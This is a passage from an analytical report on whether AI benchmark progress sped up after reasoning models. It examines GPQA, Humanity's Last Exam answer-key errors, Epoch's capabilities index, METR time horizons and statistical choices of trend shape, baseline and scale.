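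Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, since an unusually easy set raises both scores. The uncertainty in the lead depends on the questions that only one of them gets right. In Artificial Analysis' results, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 96.3% to 95.3%, or two questions. If Astra solved five that Gemini missed and Gemini solved three that Astra missed, the standard error of the lead would be √(5 + 3), or 2.8 questions, which is larger than the lead.

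Differences in how people run the test can affect scores about as much as differences between the leading models. Vals AI measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.45%, while Google reported 94.3%, a wider gap than the one between first and third place in Vals AI's ranking. Epoch AI tried various prompts and randomness settings on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and repeating the same set-up produced a similar spread.

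Developers' own scores seem trustworthy enough for measuring a large jump. Epoch AI reran eight models and found no significant difference from the published score for any of them. The standard errors were two to three points, so modest inflation would not show up in this check. The seven scores that developers published themselves averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's, and only DeepSeek-R1's was lower. A bias of that size is negligible compared with o1's gain of 17.9 points.

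Sampling error makes the baseline uncertain. GPT-4's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores each have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the rise between them could reflect a rate of anywhere from 24 to 57 points a year. o1's lead, calculated from percentage points, would be 0.5 years rather than 0.2 at the slowest rate and almost zero at the fastest.

### Humanity's Last Exam

As models neared GPQA's ceiling, developers turned to a harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the project, which introduced the test in January 2025. Because this was four months after o1-preview appeared, the test's entry is "no trend available".

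The answer keys for Humanity's Last Exam are much less reliable than GPQA Diamond's. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for biology, checked the exam's biology and chemistry answers against published research and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

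Physics did better in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which found 16 incorrect or physically impossible answers among 99 multi-step questions. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

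The way each test's questions were selected probably explains much of the difference. When a question's answer key is wrong, any model that solves the question correctly is marked wrong, so selecting questions that models fail will pick up many wrong keys. GPQA Diamond's rule tended to exclude wrong keys, because two experts seldom arrive independently at the same wrong answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam with specialists and AI models. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Many revisions may have been slight, because the team also corrected the explanations that accompany the answers, so the effect on scores is a better guide to how many questions were unusable. Eight leading models gained 7–10 points on average across the revised exam, and 30–40 points on the questions whose wording or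 answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the questions compared had faults that lowered models' scores.

A correction of 7–10 points is as large as the whole rise on GPQA Diamond from o3's announcement to GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the original and revised exams therefore can't be compared directly, and the same is true of FrontierMath's two editions.

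## Did indices that combine many benchmarks change pace?

The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. Reasoning models started about 0.7 years ahead of the chat models' trend, and their lead had grown to 1.3 years by February 2025. Reasoning models may not have caused the whole change, because chat models had also begun to improve faster some months before o1-preview.

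An index that combines many benchmarks can provide the earlier trend that tests such as AIME and FrontierMath lack. Many models have scores on both an older test and a newer one, and these scores can link the two tests into one longer record.

### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues, with a capability C for each model and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark:

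expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope by comparing WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
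| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Solving the equation for C gives:

first model: 145.4 + ln(0.39 ÷ 0.61) ÷ 0.08 = 139.8

second model: 145.4 + ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28) ÷ 0.21 = 149.9

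The second model comes out ten points ahead, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. A single score would be too noisy, so Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch estimates the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together from the scores alone. It doesn't use release dates, so the calculation doesn't build in an upward trend.

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. Those numbers are arbitrary, but equal differences should represent equal improvements anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum. Every other model's score has an uncertainty range, which is wide for older models. For example, GPT-4's score of 126.2 has a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1.

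The index inherits some faults from its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, which would make the model look more capable than it is. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch adds scores from its own runs and from independent rankings. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

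### How soon would a doubled pace show up?

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden speed-up. They simulated models whose capability began to grow two, four or eight times as fast at a certain date, and gave them benchmark scores with random noise. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates. They counted an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

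With moderate noise, a doubled pace was detectable within two or three months when all the models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

False alarms were common, though. When the invented models improved at a constant rate, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and 54% in the worst conditions. If real accelerations occurred half the time and the method caught every one, an alarm would be right only 72% of the time (1 ÷ 1.38). Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

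On real scores, the same procedure found a bend in the trend in April 2024. The yearly rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 on the scale used then, a reported 1.95-fold increase. This fell just short of the doubling required to count as an acceleration.

### December 2025: a bend in April 2024

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at one date, tried 5,000 dates, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors.

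| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate ÷ earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch estimated the ranges with a bootstrap. It drew models at random from its data, allowing repeats, and refitted the lines each time to see how much the results changed. The speed-up was robust, since even the low end of its range is 1.3, but the date moved by as much as 17 months.

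A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. Across 2,000 resampled sets of records, it did so 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. Epoch converts the BIC result to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend, which is a probability of about 85% if the two shapes were considered equally likely beforehand.

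Those are good odds, but Epoch compared only two candidates. It didn't test a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, which would also fit better than a straight line if progress had been speeding up all along. Some of the early scores were also very uncertain. For example, the score for PaLM, from April 2022, could have been anywhere from 99 to 119.

### April 2026: eight curves, four measures

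Four months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend. Three were a single straight line, a line with a possible bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were curves that sped up smoothly, ranging from a gentle logarithmic increase to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date.

This time Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast later scores. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cut-off date, predicted the scores of later models, then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the six months after the cut-off. A flexible curve can match past scores closely by fitting noise, but it then tends to forecast badly, so this test is tougher than the one in December.

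Epoch ran the comparison on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete. The other two were new indices that Epoch built from results on individual questions. One combined mathematics tests, and the other used only WeirdML.

The mathematics index links the hardest level of MATH, which chat models could partly solve, to a mock AIME, the MathArena contests and FrontierMath. Each question has its own difficulty and slope. The index uses the version of FrontierMath from before the June 2026 corrections, but this probably has a limited effect on the results. A question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard question that nearly every model fails, so it adds little information about which model is better.

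Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for chat models and reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models jumped above the chat models' line and then improved two to three times as fast. MATH alone couldn't show the faster rate because o1 already scored close to the maximum, but the combined index could keep rising.

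The exact shape of the trend remains uncertain, because several of the smoothly accelerating curves forecast nearly as well as two separate lines on individual measures. If one of those curves is right, reasoning models were part of a speed-up that had already begun. Forecasting with two lines also requires knowing whether the next model will be a reasoning model, and nobody could have fitted the second line until several such models existed. The result is therefore better evidence that the faster pace continued in 2025 than that anyone could have predicted it.

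On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. But WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

Epoch warns against generalising from the other three measures, since they focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

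### September 2026: how many years ahead?

Epoch AI updated the two trend lines with data from 1 September 2026. The line for reasoning models covers 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and rises by 14 points a year. The line for other models covers ten, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6.4 points a year.

Epoch's trend values can be converted into years directly. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the chat line at about 132.6:

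(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6.4 = 0.7 years

No time needs subtracting, because both values are for the same day. The chat line ends on 27 February 2025 with GPT-4.5, by which time the lead had almost doubled:

(143.8 − 135.6) ÷ 6.4 = 1.3 years

The last row of the table extends the chat line at the same rate to the release of Claude Fable 5.

| Date | Reasoning line | Chat line | Lead in points | Lead in years |
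|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 27 February 2025 | 143.8 | 135.6 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 143.7 (extended) | 18.2 | 2.8 |

The level shift accounts for the first 0.7 years of the lead. After that, the lead grows by about 1.2 years each year, so by June 2026 the slope change had contributed almost three-quarters of the total.

These figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although a lead that large is possible on the ECI, unlike on a percentage score. At the chat models' rate, ten years of progress equals 64 points, so the first reasoning models would have needed a score of about 197 to be ten years ahead. Claude Fable 5 reached only 162.5 almost two years later. If both rates continued, the reasoning models' lead would pass ten years in 2032.

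The initial jump was also small compared with the usual variation between models. Epoch calculated a 90% range for where the next record on each line should fall. In September 2024 the range was 133.3 to 140.6 for a reasoning model and about 127.3 to 137.7 for a chat model, so a good chat model could have matched a weak reasoning model. By the end of February 2025 the two ranges no longer overlapped. The evidence for a gap between the lines is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the initial jump.

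Five of the ten models on the chat line came out after o1-preview, so ending the baseline in September 2024 would change the lead.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The unit is easier to picture than an ECI point. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

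log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The time horizon is the human time at which the chance of success is 50%. At that point the log-odds are zero, so log₂(human time) = a ÷ b. GPT-5's time horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes.

That figure describes how hard the tasks are, and GPT-5 usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

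Unlike most of the benchmarks, this measure reaches back well before 2024, because METR also tested old models. GPT-2, from November 2019, has a horizon of 0.04 minutes, and the version of GPT-4 from November 2023 has one of 8.6 minutes. That is 7.7 doublings in four years, or one every 6.2 months. The record before o1-preview was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18.7 minutes. For o3, the conversion is:

log₂(91.3 ÷ 18.7) = 2.29 doublings

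2.29 ÷ 1.93 − 0.82 = 0.4 years

The horizons in the table are METR's original measurements, as collected by Epoch for its December analysis.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | starting record |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 30 minutes | 0.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 0.1 |
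| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.6 |

The horizon did not jump at o1-preview, which did worse on these tasks than the upgraded chat model that followed six weeks later. But it grew faster from then on, doubling every 3.9 months between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from under two hours to more than twenty, and the estimate for GPT-2 is very rough. If GPT-2's true horizon was 0.13 minutes, the top of its range, the earlier growth rate was slower and o3's lead was 0.7 years.

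Other estimates also show that the doubling time got shorter. Ho and colleagues cite METR's first paper, in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports METR's own fitted doubling times for 26 models up to April 2026, which are about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

A more basic worry is that a doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR had assumed a straight-line relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to curve, and their version predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30.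 A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This could have created a false speed-up in 2024, when the best models were crossing that range, but it seems not to have done so in METR's published figures. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons, because METR fits a straight line that smooths out the flat stretch. The published trend is therefore a fair guide to ability, even though some of the times attached to it are wrong.

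### Did the pace change before o1-preview?

The December analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Its 90% range ends on 19 August, also before the release. If the date is right, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already on the faster trend, and something other than reasoning models must have started it.

The chat models' scores give this objection some support. In the September data, the record rose only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It then rose 3.5 points in less than four months, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a rate of 11 points a year. Chat models kept up that pace until GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one.

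The flat year may be a measurement error. GPT-4's range spans more than nine points, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If the original GPT-4 was closer to that level, chat models improved fairly steadily and there was no change in early 2024 to explain. The data can't rule this out, but they don't favour it either.

A better reply concerns the method. The December analysis required its two lines to meet, so it had no way of representing a jump. Suppose that the September lines are correct and that reasoning models arrived with a jump of 4.7 points and a faster rate. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the chat line at

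4.7 ÷ (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years before 12 September 2024

which is early February 2024. A pair of joined lines would have to bend somewhere between that date and September to follow both sets of models as well as it could. April is within that period. A bend in April is therefore just what this method should find if the change really came with o1-preview, and the bootstrap wouldn't correct the error, because every refit joins the lines in the same way.

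Epoch's December analysis also fitted joined lines to METR's time-horizon figures and found a later change, a 40% speed-up in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. Those figures had no jump that would have moved the fitted bend earlier.

The early and late gains may also have had the same cause. Epoch notes that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, let models spend more computation on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The additional reinforcement learning could have improved a chat model before any developer released a reasoning model. That would fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strong results on SWE-bench, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about the model's training to confirm or rule this out.

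The early date is a weak argument against reasoning models as a cause of the speed-up, since the method would produce an early date whether or not they contributed. The rate of 11 points a year among chat models is a stronger argument. It suggests that at least part of the speed-up began without long reasoning, although it is based on four models over four months.

### Are the models of late 2026 still on the line?

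The table compares the reasoning line with the best score any model had reached by each date. The two were close in the summer.

| Date | Reasoning line | Best score so far | Record holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2026 | 160.1 | 161.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 13 August 2026 | 164.5 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 3 December 2026 | 168.8 (range 165.2 to 175.0) | not in the September data | |

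By mid-August the record was two points below the trend line, or about seven weeks behind. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come out in July without beating it. A gap this small means little because the record rises in steps. More than three months passed between o1-mini and o1, and again between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch's data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best model in early December would need to score about six points above Claude Fable 5 to be on the line.

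Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up again, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

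Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the second period to mid-August, to include the two months without a new record, lowers the ratio to 1.4. Both ratios are within METR's range. However, much of the increase was Anthropic catching up. Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 when it came out, while Fable 5 took the overall record, so Anthropic's rate overstates how fast the frontier moved.

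The time horizon had become difficult to measure by then. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

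If the horizon had doubled every 129 days from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, it would have reached about 19 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI reported its results for GPT-6 Astra. A working week is roughly twice that, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the newer tasks are longer and more open-ended than the old ones.

In the same update, METR tested models on work that a computer can't easily grade. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has results from before o1-preview, so they can't show whether progress on such work sped up.

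## How much does the answer depend on the baseline and the scale?

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. On Epoch AI's index, the gain from Claude 3 Opus to o1 equals between 0.1 and 19 extra years of progress, depending on which earlier models are used to calculate the yearly rate. Switching between percentage points and log-odds usually changes the result by less than half a year, except when scores are close to zero or the ceiling.

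### One gain, six baselines

In the index scores that Epoch AI published in December 2025, Claude 3 Opus stood at 126.6 in February 2024 and o1 at 142.3 that December, a gain of 15.7 points in 0.8 years. The record had risen by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. At that rate:

15.7 ÷ 7.2 − 0.8 = 1.4 years

From GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the record rose at only 0.8 points a year:

15.7 ÷ 0.8 − 0.8 = 19 years

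| Baseline | Points a year | Extra years for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher to GPT-4 (December 2021 to March 2023) | 17.2 | 0.1 |
| Epoch's fitted line up to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (March 2022 to March 2023) | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Epoch's fitted line through ten chat models | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2022 to February 2024) | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2023 to February 2024) | 0.8 | 19 |

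The first row is the pre-2024 baseline taken literally. The earliest record in Epoch's data is Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and the record rose by almost 15 points in the three months from Gopher to GPT-3.5, partly because a data set's first "record" is just the model it happens to start with. The two fitted lines use every record in their periods, so one odd score at either end affects them less. By those lines, o1 was between 1.1 and 1.7 years ahead, a more believable range than 0.1 to 19.

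The early scores are also very uncertain. The 19-year figure relies on a 0.77-point difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose uncertainty ranges are 18 and 13 points wide. If GPT-4's true score were one point lower, the figure would fall to 7.8 years, and if it were one point higher, Claude 3 Opus would never have set a record and the formula would give no answer. By September 2026, Epoch AI had recalculated the index and the difference had shrunk to 0.32 points, so the same calculation now gives 48 years.

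The 1.4-year figure is only slightly less fragile. GPT-3.5's score could be anywhere from 104 to 122, and if it is 112 instead of 118.6, o1's lead falls to 0.3 years.

The baseline matters because the index was flat in 2023. GPT-4 held the top spot for roughly a year, which Epoch AI describes as the longest lead of any model. A stall like this makes the next gain look abrupt because it lowers the earlier rate, and a count that starts at the end of the stall leaves out the time spent waiting. Counting from GPT-4 instead of Claude 3 Opus, at 7.2 points a year, puts o1 only 0.5 years ahead of the trend rather than 1.4, so most of the 1.4 years made up for the stall.

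### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

Suppose a model's log-odds on an invented test rise by exactly 1 every year, from −4 to 4.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 9 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

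An analyst who works in percentage points and uses years 1 to 3 as the baseline gets a rate of 5.1 points a year, so the next two years appear to contain 5.5 extra years of progress. Another analyst, who uses years 4 to 6, gets 23.1 points a year and finds that progress has fallen a full year behind by year 8. Both are wrong, because the model improved at the same pace throughout. Kearns notes a similar dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly in larger models, where the answer can depend on how researchers score the test.

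Some independent evidence supports log-odds as the better scale. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some, and tried to predict them from the rest. They compared seven ways of rescaling the scores and twelve prediction methods. Of the combinations that could predict every missing score, the best used log-odds, with a typical error of 4.6 points. This suggests that scores on different tests are more consistently related in log-odds, but it doesn't show that they rise in a straight line over time.

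Log-odds also magnify noise in scores near 100%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that rerunning the same test can move a score by one to three points, and that using different test software can move it by more than five. A two-point change equals 0.08 in log-odds at 50%, or about a month of progress on the invented test, but 0.53 at 95%, or half a year.

On the real tests, the choice of scale mattered less than the choice of baseline or starting record. The table shows the largest change each choice made to the results for MATH, SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and Codeforces. It excludes purely hypothetical scores for GPT-4 and different scoring methods.

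| Gain | Changing the scale | Changing the baseline or starting record |
|---|---|---|
| o1 on MATH | 0.4 years | 1.3 years |
| o3 on SWE-bench Verified | 0.3 years | 1.0 years |
| o3 on GPQA Diamond | 0.1 years | 0.8 years |
| o3 on Codeforces | does not apply | 3.6 years |

The choice of scale mattered little on these tests because most scores were in the middle of the range, where the S-curve is nearly straight. AIME is an exception because GPT-4o started at 9%, where the curve bends more.

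Measures without a maximum also need a choice of scale. Measured in doublings, o3 was 0.4 years ahead of the earlier trend on METR's time horizon. Measured in minutes, it was 33 years ahead, because the horizon grew by 2.1 minutes a year from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 of November 2023, and then by a total of 73 minutes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3. Doublings are clearly the right unit here, since the horizon had already grown about 200-fold in four years, but a linear plot of minutes would show an enormous break.

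### When the ceiling is wrong

Suppose a tenth of the invented test's answer keys are wrong, so that a perfect solver scores 90% and every published score is nine-tenths of the true one. The table shows the yearly gain in log-odds that an analyst would calculate under three assumptions about the ceiling.

| Step | Assumes 100% | Assumes 90% (correct) | Assumes 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 to 6 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
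| Year 6 to 7 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Year 7 to 8 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Year 8 to 9 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

Setting the ceiling too high produces a false slowdown, though an error of ten points has little effect until scores pass about 70%. Setting it even one point too low produces a false speed-up, making the last year look 69% faster than it was. If the assumed ceiling is below the best score, the log-odds of that score are undefined.

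One way to estimate the ceiling is to fit an S-curve to the scores and see where it levels out. Krakauer did this for MATH and four other benchmarks. Besides the straight line, he tried a logistic curve, which is symmetrical, and a Gompertz curve, which approaches its maximum more slowly than it rises at the start. A lower AIC means a better fit.

| Benchmark | Best fit | Fitted maximum | AIC, line | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | Records |
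|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Logistic | 92% | 29.6 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 8 |
| MATH | Line | none | 36.0 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Logistic | 94% | 27.0 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Gompertz | 104% | 37.0 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 10 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Line | none | 43.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 10 |

The fitted maximums of 104% for HumanEval and 92% for GPQA Diamond are impossible, because no model can score above 100% and GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when Krakauer's data ended. Using the 92% ceiling would raise o3's lead on GPQA Diamond from 0.9 to 1.4 years, counting from GPT-4's release, whereas using the audited ceiling barely changes it.

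The choice of curve is clear for only two of the five benchmarks. A difference of d in AIC corresponds to odds of e^(d/2). The odds favor the line over the logistic curve by about 40 to 1 on MATH, and the logistic curve over the line by more than 600 to 1 on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU and GSM8K, the odds between the line and the logistic curve are below 2 to 1.

Even the result for GPQA depends on having enough data for AIC to be reliable. Krakauer warns that his samples are small and his conclusions provisional. A standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1) ÷ (n − k − 1) to the AIC of a curve with k parameters and n points. With eight points, that adds 13.3 for the four-parameter logistic curve and 2.4 for the line, which cuts the odds in favor of the logistic curve from over 600 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Statisticians usually count the amount of scatter as a parameter too, and the corrected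 AIC then favors the line. Eight records are too few to tell whether GPQA scores followed an S-curve, let alone where it levels out.

### Record-setters or every release?

A series of record scores shows what the best model could do, but it also preserves lucky results and can rise faster merely because companies release models more often. For example, if a laboratory's best internal model improves by 12 index points a year and the laboratory releases once a year, its public record is six points behind on average. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to half a point. The public record then gains an extra 5.5 points, almost half a year of progress, although the research hasn't got any faster.

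This isn't far from what happened. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 was the only model to set a record in 2023, while six models did so in 2024. To check whether this could explain the speed-up, Epoch AI prepared its data for the April 2026 comparison in four ways:

- only models that beat every earlier one
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
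- the best score so far on each day
- the same daily series, but with a straight line drawn from each record to the next, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress

The main conclusions held for all four, which is good evidence that release frequency didn't create the speed-up.

The choice between counting every release and counting only records made more difference to a claimed break in spring 2026. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's earlier trend. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos was 5.8 points above a line rising by about 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only one point above the same line. A series of records includes Mythos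 but drops Opus 4.7, so the trend appears to bend upwards. When every release is included, Mythos stands out, but Opus 4.7 is back near the line.

Anthropic also tried bending the trend at each of the three models before Mythos, and the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. The lowest ratio comes from the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, for which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year. When the bend is so close to the end of the data, the later slope depends on very few models, and mostly on the newest.

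### One bend or a smooth curve?

Fitting two joined lines to a benchmark trend will produce a bend even if progress sped up gradually. Suppose a hypothetical index's growth rate rises steadily from 6 to 16 points a year over four years. With evenly spaced records, the best-fitting pair of lines bends at year 2, with slopes of 8.5 and 13.5 points a year. If the same steady speed-up continues for two more years, the bend moves to year 3. The bend's date therefore depends on the period covered and need not mark a particular event.

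Epoch's December 2025 data covered four years, and the fitted bend fell in April 2024, only four months after the midpoint. Either a gradual speed-up or a real change in 2024 could have produced a bend there. The April 2026 comparison is better evidence for a real change, because separate lines for chat and reasoning models did better overall than the smooth curves.

The date of a bend in a trend is usually much less certain than its existence. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted joined lines to METR's time-horizon records and put the bend in February or March 2024. Epoch had put it in October 2024 using the same kind of fit. The post then refitted the lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the records. Half of the resulting bends fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

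The post first treated the early date as a reason to doubt that reasoning models caused the change. Its author later drew separate lines for chat models and reasoning models, including models that hadn't set records, and called the result good evidence that reasoning was responsible. Only the choice of curve and models had changed, while METR's measurements stayed the same.

### How heavily to penalise the bend

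The strength of the evidence for a bend depends on the penalty for its extra parameters. AIC favours Epoch's two lines over its single line by 13.5 to 1, and BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily, favours them by 5.7 to 1. With the small-sample correction, the AIC odds fall to about 4 to 1, or about 2 to 1 if the scatter counts as a parameter, which is only weak evidence for a bend. Even these lower odds may overstate the evidence, because Epoch searched 5,000 possible dates for the bend, which gives more freedom to fit noise than one ordinary parameter.

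A commenter on the METR post objected that BIC is an arbitrary way of deciding how much to distrust a bend. He proposed stating the odds before looking at the data, and suggested 4 to 1 in favour of a single line as an example. The data then change those odds. If BIC's 5.7 to 1 is a fair summary of Epoch's evidence, the result is

5.7 ÷ 4 = 1.4 to 1 in favour of a bend

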